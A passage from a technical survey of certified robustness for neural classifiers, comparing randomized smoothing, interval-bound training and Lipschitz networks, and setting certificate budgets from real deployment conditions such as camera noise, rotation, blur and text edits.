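### Classes that shrink as the noise grows

Smoothing also changes which label the classifier gives. Suppose a base classifier with one input answers "cat" between −1 and 1 and "dog" everywhere else. Near the edge of the cat region, noise can move a copy of the input out on either side, so "dog" gains votes. At σ = 1, the smoothed classifier answers "cat" only between −0.93 and 0.93, and at σ = 1.4 only between −0.48 and 0.48. Above σ = 1.48, it answers "dog" for every input, whichever certificate is used.

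In high dimensions, much less noise is enough to eliminate a bounded decision region. Noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of σ√d, or about 55σ. If the base classifier predicts "cat" only within a distance of 10 from some point, the smoothed classifier never predicts "cat" once σ exceeds about 0.18. A region with a flat boundary doesn't shrink, so shrinkage mainly affects classes surrounded by others.

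Mohapatra and colleagues proved in 2020 that decision regions shrink in this way, which makes some classes lose more accuracy than others. They also found that training on noisy pictures doesn't necessarily prevent the shrinking. Such training can help by teaching the base classifier to answer "cat" on the distant noisy copies, but those copies become harder to recognise as σ grows.

### Fitting the noise to each picture

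The ImageNet table uses the best noise level for each radius, but a deployed system normally has to use a single level for all of them. In Carlini and colleagues' results, only σ = 1.0 certified anything at radius 3.0, but it certified 50.0% at radius 0.5, compared with 71.1% for σ = 0.25.

One remedy is to choose σ separately for each picture. In 2024, Kung and Chen proposed an efficient way to search for the σ that gives a picture its largest radius. But the simplest use of such a search doesn't produce a valid certificate. Suppose the search picks σ = 1 for a cat picture and certifies a radius of 2. The proof covers a classifier that uses σ = 1 for every picture. An attacker could alter the picture slightly so that the search picks σ = 0.25, and the classifier might then answer "dog".

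*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes the drawbacks of earlier attempts to vary the noise level σ from picture to picture. Some systems store the σ they assigned to each previous picture, so a certificate depends on which pictures were processed before it. Another approach has a valid proof but allows σ to vary only slightly. A third always uses the largest σ that certifies the picture, which often doesn't give the largest certified radius.

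Sun and colleagues proved that the certificate holds if σ stays the same throughout the certified region, and they formalised the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They use one smoothed classifier to choose σ and another to label the image. The whole system's certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. Choosing σ this way makes certification about 60% slower.

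Their ImageNet results, in per cent, show what this gains:

| Radius | σ = 0.5 for all pictures | σ = 1.0 for all pictures | σ chosen for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 60.6 |
| 1.0 | 52.4 | 37.4 | 48.0 |
| 1.5 | 34.8 | 29.4 | 33.6 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 17.0 |

A single system now comes close to σ = 0.5 at small radii without dropping to zero at 2.0. But the better fixed noise level still outperforms it in every row, even though Sun and colleagues gave their system extra training. The smaller noise level can't help their system at large radii because, with 10,000 copies, σ = 0.5 can't certify any radius above 1.6. At 2.0, the system therefore can't certify any picture it assigns to that level.

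### The dimension limit

For a given σ, the cap on the certified ℓ2 radius doesn't depend on image size, but the cap on the ℓ∞ radius shrinks as images get larger, because an ℓ∞ change of ε can have an ℓ2 length of ε√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. At σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies, the largest ℓ∞ radius is 17.5/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2.5/255 for ImageNet. Certifying an ImageNet image at the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 with the same number of copies would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

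Changing the noise distribution helps little. Blum and colleagues showed this for arbitrary classifiers in 2020, and papers led by Greg Yang and Aounon Kumar proved related limits the same year. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call the result an "ℓ∞ barrier" in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, with a reachable radius that shrinks as 1/√d.

Cohen and colleagues pointed out that larger images tolerate more noise. For example, averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels in a 224-by-224 image gives a 56-by-56 image whose noise has a quarter of the standard deviation. The ℓ∞ radius would stay the same if σ could grow in proportion to √d, where d is the number of values in the image. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so σ would have to be seven times as large. But the ImageNet results in the tables above use a σ of at most 1.0, the same maximum that researchers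 use for CIFAR-10.

#### A second noise distribution

The limit applies to proofs that use only the label probabilities under one kind of noise. The worst classifier in such proofs, which has a flat boundary, makes some of its mistakes on fairly short noise vectors. Li and colleagues therefore take a second vote with noise of limited length. If the base classifier is nearly always right on those shorter vectors, most of its mistakes must lie further out, and an attacker has to move the picture further to reach them.

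Their theorem assumes that the base classifier makes no mistakes at all up to the maximum length. If d is large enough, it guarantees a radius of at least

0.02σ√d

The radius would be 1.1σ for CIFAR-10 and 7.8σ for ImageNet, about twice the ordinary cap. Because it grows with √d, the corresponding ℓ∞ radius doesn't shrink as images get larger. But the theorem is about exact probabilities, and no finite sample can show that there are no mistakes.

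Measured gains are much smaller. Gupta, Gupta and colleagues repeated the tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023). At radii of 2.0 and above, the second vote added at most about 10 points on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10.

Even these gains depend on the type of noise. The method needs generalised Gaussian noise, which gives more weight to short vectors than ordinary Gaussian noise does. With ordinary noise, the second vote gained nothing. The following CIFAR-10 results are for σ = 1.00 and networks trained to give consistent answers across noisy copies:

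| Noise and certificate | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised noise, one vote | 13.8% | 5.1% |
| Generalised noise, two votes | 15.7% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary Gaussian noise, one vote | 16.1% | 8.9% |

The second vote improves the certificate for generalised noise, but in this comparison the original method with ordinary noise still certifies more images. The √d theorem shows that the barrier isn't absolute, though it hasn't yet led to much improvement, at least on CIFAR-10.

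### Counting the other labels separately

The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) treats all votes against "cat" as if they were for a single rival. Cohen and colleagues also proved a version that uses the chance of the strongest rival:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

p_A is the chance of the top label and p_B is the chance of the runner-up. Suppose "cat" gets 99% and ten other labels share the remaining 1% equally. The simple formula gives a certified radius of 2.33σ, and the full one gives 2.71σ. If "cat" gets 45% and no other label gets more than 5%, the simple formula certifies nothing, while the full one gives 0.76σ.

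The full formula needs a confidence limit for every label. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, and dividing the 0.1% chance of error among that many limits makes each one loose. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, combine the rare labels, which usually leaves three to five groups. In their ImageNet test at σ = 0.5, separate limits for all labels did well at larger radii, and the simple formula did well at smaller ones. Grouping was a compromise that worked across the range, with no noticeable extra computation.

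It doesn't raise the cap, though. When all 100,000 copies agree, there are no rival votes to separate, and dividing the chance of error among three groups lowers the largest radius slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.77σ.

### What unlimited sampling would leave

More samples give a more precise estimate of p, but they can't make the base classifier more accurate under noise. At σ = 1, certifying a radius of 3.0 requires the base classifier to label at least 99.87% of noisy copies correctly, no matter how many copies one draws.

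Lei and colleagues certified the same ImageNet model with 10,000 copies and with 100,000. The increase raised certified accuracy from 27.0% to 28.0% at a radius of 2.0, and from 22.0% to 22.6% at 2.5. So most pictures that fail at these radii fail because the votes are too divided. The gain could be greater at 3.0, which is close to the cap for 10,000 copies, but they did not test that radius.

A better proof could certify larger radii without changing the classifier, if it used information beyond the label probabilities. To test how much larger the radii could be, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier outside its certified radii, at σ = 0.25. They changed the label for 17% of certified pictures within 1.5 times the radius and for 53% within twice the radius. No valid certificate for that 53% could reach twice the current radius. The true radius is unknown for the rest.

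A certificate can also use the base classifier's smoothness. If the classifier's scores can change only gradually, it cannot have the flat boundary used in the proof, where the answer switches abruptly. Delattre and colleagues used a limit on how fast the scores can change to derive a larger radius. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.12, this brought certified accuracy closer to accuracy under attack. But the advantage fades when σ is large or the vote is nearly unanimous, which are the conditions that produce a large radius.

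They also had to estimate the rate of change by searching for steep places near each picture. A search can miss the steepest place, so the resulting radius is an estimate and not a certificate. For one standard network trained at σ = 0.5, they found a rate of 19 by searching, but the upper limit they proved by multiplying the limits for each layer was about 9.7 billion. For LiResNet, a network designed to change gradually, the two figures were 4.8 and 6.

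## The case for better certificates in interval bounds and Lipschitz networks

Randomized smoothing needs thousands of noisy copies of each picture, and its certificates have a small chance of being wrong. Two other families of certificates avoid both problems by using the network's weights to calculate how much its scores can change. Interval bounds track a box of inputs through the network and are mostly used for ℓ∞ budgets. Lipschitz networks have a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change.

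### How interval bounds lose precision

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in a network with a range. Suppose a network has one input x, answers "cat" when its output is positive, and computes

f(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The last two terms cancel, so the output is always 0.5 and the answer is robust at any budget. For the input x = 1 and a budget ε of at most 1, the interval calculation has three steps:

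1. The input lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.
2. Each ReLU term lies in the same range.
3. The lowest output combines the smallest first term with the largest second term, which gives 0.5 + (1 − ε) − (1 + ε) = 0.5 − 2ε.

No input produces that combination, because the two terms are always equal. The intervals keep the range of each term but not the relationship between them. The lower bound reaches zero at ε = 0.25, so certification fails at that size and above.

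In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), the rule for a whole layer with weights W is to multiply the centre of the box by W and its width by |W|, which is W with its minus signs removed. The terms that add up to the new width therefore can't cancel, and the error grows with the perturbation size.

The error in interval bounds multiplies with depth. Suppose one layer turns u and v into u + v and u − v, and the next recovers u and v by taking half the sum and half the difference. If u and v can each move by ε, the intervals after both layers let each move by 2ε. Five such pairs of layers return their input unchanged, but the computed range is 32 times too wide. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) likewise describes the error as growing exponentially with depth.

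#### Linear relaxations

A linear relaxation keeps the connection between neurons by bounding each one with two straight-line functions of the input instead of two numbers. When ε is at most 1, x can't be negative, so ReLU(x) is x and the calculation gives 0.5 + x − x = 0.5. At larger ε, x can have either sign, so the ReLU bends inside the range and the neuron is called unstable. The two lines must enclose the bend, and the space between them is error. With the best choice of lines, the lower bound beyond ε = 1 is 0.5 − (ε² − 1)/(2ε).

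| Budget ε | True output | Interval lower bound | Linear lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.25 |

The linear bound certifies this input up to a budget of about 1.62, more than six times the budget that intervals certify. A complete verifier removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. Here, both terms equal x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so the output is 0.5 either way. But a network with k unstable neurons may need up to 2^k cases, and larger budgets make more neurons unstable.

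### Training on the computed worst case

Unlike ordinary training, certified training helps keep these bounds tight. For each training picture, it computes the lowest score the true label and the highest scores the wrong labels could get within the budget, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those scores.

Training can tighten the bounds by shrinking the weights. With a weight w in front of both ReLU terms, the lower bound in the example becomes 0.5 − 2wε, so certification needs w below 0.5 at a budget of 0.5 and below 0.25 at a budget of 1. Shrinking w is harmless in the example because the terms cancel, but in a real network the weights also help distinguish the classes. Training can also switch neurons off, since a neuron that always returns 0 adds no width to the bounds. Both changes make the classifier cruder, and certifying at a larger budget requires more of both.

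Interval training lowers clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images. In tests by Mao and colleagues, a seven-layer network reached 91.27% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. With interval training, it reached 67.49% when trained for perturbations of up to 2/255 and 48.51% for perturbations of up to 8/255.

Tighter bounds don't reliably solve this. CROWN-IBP, which adds a linear relaxation to the intervals during training, certified 57.11% of pictures at 2/255, compared with 55.99% for plain intervals. At 8/255 it certified 32.59%, while plain intervals certified 35.28%. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds make the training loss change abruptly as the weights change, so it is harder to minimise.

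Training every picture at the same large radius causes some of the loss in clean accuracy. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) instead trains each picture at the largest radius the network can currently certify for it, up to a limit. On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 48.94% to 62.21%, while the average certified radius stayed at about 41% of the limit. Mixing some ordinary training into the baseline gave 62.84% clean accuracy with almost the same average radius, so most of this gain doesn't need individual radii. Individual radii helped more at higher clean accuracy. At 75%, they doubled the average radius from 9% to 18% of the limit.

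### The gap to adversarial training

Adversarial training also loses accuracy as the budget grows, so the accuracy lost to certification is best judged against that loss. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues made this comparison in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023), first on artificial data. Each input was a point on one of two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, with radii that differed by 20, and a small network had to learn from 500 examples which sphere a point was on. They trained one version of the network adversarially and another with the linear relaxation that Wong and Kolter introduced in 2017, then attacked both.

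As the ℓ2 budget grew, the certified version fell further behind on both unaltered and attacked inputs. A perfectly robust classifier exists at budgets below 10, so the gap there isn't due to the data. In a variant with a budget of 5, where the attacker could perturb inputs only along certain random directions, the certified version's error under attack was up to 45 percentage points higher.

The gap also widened on CIFAR-10:

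| ℓ2 budget | Adversarial training, accuracy under attack | Linear relaxation, accuracy under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/255 | 78.3% | 76.7% | 1.6 |
| 18/255 | 75.4% | 68.4% | 7.0 |
| 36/255 | 70.2% | 55.3% | 14.9 |
| 72/255 | 61.4% | 37.0% | 24.4 |

Both columns come from attacks, so a loose verifier can't be the cause. Training on loose bounds produced a less robust network. De Bartolomeis and colleagues suspect unstable neurons, whose number during training rose with the budget on both datasets. They acknowledge that they could not vary the number of unstable neurons alone, so the evidence is correlational.

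The pattern doesn't extend to all certified training. On MNIST in ℓ∞, the interval method from *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* beat adversarial training at every perturbation size, and its lead grew from 0.4 points at 0.1 to 21.7 points at 0.4. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, the best certified method was 4.9 points behind adversarial training at 2/255 and 7.9 behind at 4/255, but 2.5 ahead at 8/255. The lead at 8/255 is partly due to a weak baseline. The adversarially trained network had 30.2% accuracy under attack, whereas Mao and colleagues got 42.48% at the same size from a stronger form of adversarial training on their seven-layer network, well above any of their certified networks. The widening gap is therefore best established for linear relaxations in ℓ2.

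### Training on smaller boxes

Researchers who work on interval training have responded to the loss of accuracy by no longer bounding the whole budget during training. SABR first runs an attack to find a damaging change, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around that change, inside the full box. In the ReLU example with a budget of 0.5, intervals over the full box give a lower bound of −0.5, so training would change the weights. A box of radius 0.2 gives a lower bound of 0.1, so training can leave the weights unchanged.

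The training loss then no longer covers every permitted change. The certificates are still valid because a complete verifier checks the full box afterwards, but they take far longer to compute than interval bounds. Mao and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 seconds per picture. Another method, MTL-IBP, makes a similar compromise by training on a weighted average of the loss under attack and the interval loss.

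How much smaller boxes help depends on the budget:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Full boxes, clean | Full boxes, certified | Small boxes, clean | Small boxes, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 77.86% | 63.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87% | 98.26% | 99.08% | 98.40% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54% | 93.80% | 98.66% | 93.68% |

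At larger budgets, small boxes still improve clean accuracy but add almost nothing to certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues found that at small budgets, the networks with the loosest intervals consistently had the highest certified accuracy. At large budgets this pattern disappeared, and loosening the bounds carelessly could reduce certified accuracy. This is probably because the verifier has to compensate for the bounds that training left loose, which it can't do when too many neurons are unstable.

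Progress has been uneven for the same reason. At 2/255, the certified accuracy of interval-based training rose from a published 52.85% in 2021 to the 65.08% that Melis and colleagues reported in 2026. At 8/255, it rose only from 34.97% to 35.84%, and about a third of that gain came from Mao and colleagues tuning the 2021 method properly.

Differences this small are hard to tell from chance. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained six networks with each of two methods. Their average certified accuracies at 8/255 were 35.05% and 34.89%, with margins of error of about half a point. De Palma thinks that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this perturbation size. But the stagnant results come mostly from variants of interval training on one seven-layer design, so they don't show that ReLU networks in general have reached a limit.

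The variants also fail on mostly the same pictures. On MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.3, each of six methods left about 600 to 640 of the 10,000 test pictures uncertified, and 452 of these were uncertified by all six. If the failures were independent, almost no pictures would be uncertified by all six. Either some digits are intrinsically hard to certify or the methods share a weakness. Since all six use intervals, this comparison can't distinguish the two explanations.

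### How a Lipschitz network certifies an input

A network is 1-Lipschitz if its list of scores never moves further than its input does. Suppose such a network gives "cat" a score of 1.9 and "dog" 1.2, with all other labels lower, so the margin is 0.7. In ℓ2, the shortest way to make the two scores equal is to lower "cat" and raise "dog" by 0.35 each, which moves the list by √(0.35² + 0.35²) = 0.495. The input has to move at least as far, so the prediction has a certified radius of 0.495. In general,

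certified radius = margin / √2

Computing the certified radius takes a single pass through the network, because the scores used for the prediction also give the margin. If the scores can change up to L times as fast as the input, the radius is divided by L. In ℓ∞, every score of a 1-Lipschitz network can change by the full size of the perturbation at the same time, so the radius is half the margin.

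A margin means little without a known limit on how fast the network's outputs can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A 1-Lipschitz network was certified as robust on the same image to a radius of about 0.24.

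Chaining layers that are each 1-Lipschitz gives a 1-Lipschitz network. Designers usually achieve this with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Some methods penalise matrices that deviate from orthogonality, and others construct the weights so that all parameter values satisfy the 1-Lipschitz limit.

A Lipschitz network's certificate is reliable only if the limit computed for each layer is not below the true value. One common way to compute this limit approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the limit too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration where flawed certification code reported 98.42% certified accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, even though attacks within that radius succeeded more often than would be possible if that accuracy were correct.

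### What limits the margin

Two pictures with different labels can't have certified radii that add up to more than the distance between them, but current radii are far too small for this to be the main obstacle. The training loss has a large effect on the radii. Cross-entropy usually involves a temperature, which divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities. At a low temperature, a small margin already gives the network high confidence, so training does little to widen it. A higher temperature leads to wider margins but lower clean accuracy. *LiST* (2026) points out that dividing the scores by the temperature is equivalent to rescaling the Lipschitz constant.

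The network's building blocks also affect the certified radius, which is smaller than the true distance to the boundary if the scores change more slowly than the limit allows. ReLU causes this gap by discarding negative values, so many designs use absolute values or sorting instead. Brau and colleagues report that ReLU can be enough in theory if each layer passes on its input unchanged alongside its result. Attention, the central component of transformers, has no limit on its rate of change. Replacements with a limit exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

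More training data improves certified accuracy, but each further gain takes more data than the last. Brau and colleagues cite *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* for the finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) show how a shortage of data limits larger networks. LipNeXt is a 1-Lipschitz design that replaces convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image. Increasing its size from 64 million to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0%, but lowered certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding training images generated by a diffusion model raised the larger network's certified accuracy to 54.9%.

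### The best results at each budget

The ℓ∞ table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. SortNet is the strongest Lipschitz network in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 contain downscaled ImageNet photographs.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues | Best newer interval-trained network, 2026 | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
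| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.16 / 98.52 | 99.25 / 98.53 | 99.01 / 98.14 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 98.85 / 93.98 | 98.46 / 93.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 67.72 / 56.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 54.84 / 40.39 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 25.69 / 18.18 |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | – | 28.62 / 14.12 | – |

The ImageNet64 figures are De Palma's, and the other 2026 figures are from Melis and colleagues.

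Interval-trained networks lead Lipschitz networks at small ℓ∞ budgets, by eight points on CIFAR-10 and ten on TinyImageNet. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz network leads by 4.6 points and has slightly higher clean accuracy. Lipschitz networks don't lead at every large budget, though. Interval training is still slightly ahead on MNIST at 0.3, which is a larger budget relative to the distance between classes. It is about 80% of half the distance between the closest MNIST digits with different labels, while 8/255 is about 30% of the corresponding half-distance for CIFAR-10.

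In ℓ2, Lipschitz networks lead at both budgets where a comparison is possible. The linear relaxation tested by De Bartolomeis and colleagues had 55.3% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 and 37.0% at 72/255, and its certified accuracy can't be higher than that. The largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 certifies 81.7% and 68.6%, although it had far more weights and extra training data. The table gives percentages from Hu and colleagues:

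| Dataset and network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AOL (2022) | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, 64 million weights | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet (2025), generated data | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, 512 million weights, generated data | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt, 512 million weights, generated data | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
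| TinyImageNet, LipNeXt, 256 million weights | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

The advantage of LipNeXt, the newest network, shrinks as the perturbation budget grows. When both are trained with generated data, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 5.5 points in clean accuracy but by only 1.3 points in certified accuracy at 108/255. Among the four networks trained without generated data, the older AOL network has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 but by far the lowest clean accuracy.

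All three budgets are small compared with those used for randomized smoothing, since the largest, 108/255, is only 0.42. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues also tested a budget of 1.0, training a separate network for each budget. LipNeXt with two billion weights had 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255, and 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy at 1.0. The best earlier certified accuracies they list for Lipschitz networks are 40.7% at 36/255, with generated data, and 14.2% at 1.0. Doubling the weights to two billion added 0.9 points at 36/255 and 1.3 at 1.0, so adding weights alone won't soon close the gap with smoothing, which already certified 37% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0 in 2019.

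## The case for taking the budget from the conditions of use

None of the common budgets describes a particular camera, road or document. People who choose the budget from the conditions of use argue that a guarantee is worth having only if it covers the kind and size of change that inputs will undergo. A classifier certified at 8/255 may still fail when its camera tilts by ten degrees, because the tilt moves edges across the picture and changes some pixel values by far more than 8/255. Tai's advice to measure slack at the deployment budget can be followed only once that budget is known.

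### From a place of use to a certificate

Finding a deployment budget and certifying at it takes six steps:

1. Describe where the system runs, what can alter its inputs, and which alterations leave the right answer unchanged.
2. Measure those alterations, or bound them from the specifications of the equipment.
3. Choose a shape for the set of permitted changes. Sensor noise alters every value slightly, a sticker alters a few pixels by any amount, a tilt is a rotation, and a typing error is an edited word.
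4. Pick the percentile of the measurements that the budget must cover, and add a margin for measurement error and slow drift.
5. Certify a test set against that set of changes.
6. Repeat the measurements while the system is running.

Bounding a high percentile takes many readings. If the readings are independent and conditions stay the same, the largest of 299 readings exceeds the 99th percentile with 95% probability. Reaching the same probability for the 99.9th percentile takes 2,995 readings.

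Suppose a company sorts parcels with a fixed camera whose mount and lamps shift over time. In 299 readings, the largest tilt is 7 degrees and the largest brightness shift is 7% of the full range. The company adds a margin and sets the budget at 10 degrees and 10%. If the largest readings reached the 99th percentile for both tilt and brightness shift, at most 2% of pictures will fall outside the budget.

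In *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) certified 70.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures for any combination of a rotation up to 10 degrees and a brightness shift up to 10%, and 61.4% for 30 degrees and 20%. If the parcels behaved like CIFAR-10, certified accuracy would be 8.8 points higher with the measured budget than with the wider one. The classifier would be right on at least 68.2% of pictures even if it got every picture outside the measured budget wrong.

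The permitted changes can be larger in one direction than the other. A lamp that dims with age, for example, only makes pictures darker. Li, Ji and colleagues, in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, give the example of a classifier on the numbers from 0 to 1 whose output changes at 0.5. For the input 0.3, a symmetric certificate can cover only 0.1 to 0.5, while an asymmetric one can cover 0 to 0.5.

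### Camera noise and the trouble with matching size alone

A camera sensor adds a small random error to every value. Suppose this error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps. The ℓ2 length of the error across a picture with d values is then close to 0.01√d, which is 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 3.9 for an ImageNet photograph. This length hardly varies between pictures of the same size.

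Classifiers can cope with mild sensor noise. Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier was right on 82.8% of unattacked ImageNet pictures while voting over copies with 25 times as much noise. But an engineer who matched the budget to the length of the sensor noise would ask for an ImageNet certificate at a radius of 3.9. The best smoothing result at a radius of 3.0 is 29%, so she might wrongly conclude that classifiers can't handle this noise.

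An attacker can move the picture the full 3.9 straight towards the decision boundary. Random noise of the same length is spread over 150,528 directions and typically moves the picture by only 0.01 in any one of them. If the boundary is flat and 0.05 away, the noise crosses it about once in 3.5 million pictures. A worst-case certificate at 3.9 requires the boundary to be 78 times as far away.

Real decision boundaries are curved, so it is better to test the noise directly. If a classifier correctly labels 10,000 noisy copies of a picture, one can be 99.9% confident that it would mislabel fewer than 0.07% of all such copies. This is the sampling step of randomized smoothing without the conversion to a radius. It gives no protection against an attacker, but none is needed when the only perturbation is sensor noise.

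Matching in ℓ∞ is also misleading. The largest of the 3,072 errors in a noisy CIFAR-10 picture is typically about nine brightness steps, so a certificate at 8/255 covers only about one such picture in 200.

### Certificates for rotation, blur and brightness

*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes the guarantees of randomized smoothing as covering additive perturbations. Everyday changes are often too large for such a guarantee. Raising every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.4 changes it by an ℓ2 distance of 22, far beyond any useful norm-ball certificate. But a person who can only adjust the brightness controls a single number that shifts all 3,072 values together.

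*TSS* randomizes the one number that describes the change, instead of adding noise to the pixels. For brightness, the smoothed classifier votes over copies of the image with random brightness shifts. Two shifts in a row equal a single shift by their sum, so the usual proof applies to the shift itself. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of σ and at least a share p of the copies are classified as "cat", no shift smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the answer. With σ = 0.3 and p = 99%, that bound is 0.70.

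Blur needs a different distribution. Two Gaussian blurs in a row equal one blur whose squared radius α is the sum of theirs, and α can't be negative. Li and colleagues found that drawing it from an exponential distribution gives better certificates than the usual bell curve. If the mean of that distribution is m, extra blur of α multiplies the chance of any wrong answer by at most e^(α/m). "Cat" therefore keeps its majority as long as

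α < m × ln(1 / (2(1 − p)))

For p = 99%, this allows extra blur of up to 3.9m.

Rotation is harder, because each rotation recalculates the pixel values and two small rotations don't exactly equal one large one. The method for rotation has three steps:

1. Rotate the picture to many angles across the permitted range.
2. Compute an upper bound on the ℓ2 distance between the picture at any angle and the nearest of these samples.
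3. Check that the ordinary ℓ2 certified radius of every sample is larger than that distance.

A certificate for 30 degrees of rotation is a chain of overlapping ℓ2 balls, so better ℓ2 certificates would also improve certificates for rotation. Certification usually took less than 200 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 on ImageNet.

The table compares certified accuracy with the accuracy of an ordinary network under attack, in per cent, on 500 pictures from each dataset:

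| Permitted change | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, ordinary network | ImageNet, certified | ImageNet, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 87.0 | 42.6 | 70.0 | 18.4 |
| Blur, α up to 16 (CIFAR-10) or 36 (ImageNet) | 63.6 | 3.4 | 51.6 | 8.2 |
| Scaling ±30% | 58.8 | 51.2 | 26.4 | 49.8 |
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 37.0 |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 61.4 | 9.0 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
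| The same, plus any ℓ2 change up to 0.05 | 55.2 | 0.4 | 26.6 | 14.0 |

For brightness and blur, the guarantees are strong and the ordinary networks do badly. For scaling and rotation on ImageNet, the ordinary network's accuracy under attack is higher than the certified share, partly because the certified networks are less accurate on unaltered pictures. The last two rows show the risk of leaving something out of the budget, as an engineer would by measuring only tilt and lighting. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 change of 0.05, less than a tenth the length of the camera noise above, lowers the ordinary network's accuracy from 9.0% to 0.4%.

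#### Learning the shape from data

*TSS* requires a list of transformations in advance. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) instead infers the likely changes from the data. For each picture, the method finds the 500 nearest neighbours in the training set and measures the directions in which these neighbours differ. The noise is large in directions where the neighbours vary a lot and close to zero elsewhere, and the certified region is an ellipsoid with the same proportions.

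In a test of smile detection, this method certified 92% of 100 pictures at σ = 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. The two noise levels aren't equivalent, though, because this method's σ is a multiple of the variation among the neighbours, which is close to zero in most directions.

The ellipsoid is also small compared with natural variation. Niazi and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per picture, which caps the radius at 1.5σ in units of the neighbours' spread. Each neighbour lies about 22 of these units from the average of all 500, because the spread adds up over 499 directions. At σ = 1, the certificate therefore covers at most 7% of the distance from that average to a neighbour. As with choosing σ separately for each picture, the proof doesn't cover a system that recomputes the shape of the noise for an altered picture.

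### Counting edits in text

For text, the budget counts edits instead of brightness steps. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies against such edits by smoothing with deletions. The classifier votes over copies of the text, where each word in a copy is dropped with probability ψ.

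Suppose an attacker replaces r words. With probability ψ^r, the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. The share of votes for the original label therefore falls by at most 1 − ψ^r. If the label had a share p of the votes, it keeps its majority as long as

p − 1 + ψ^r > 1/2

For p = 99%, the deletion rate determines how many edits of any kind the certificate covers:

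| Words deleted | Edits certified |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 3 |
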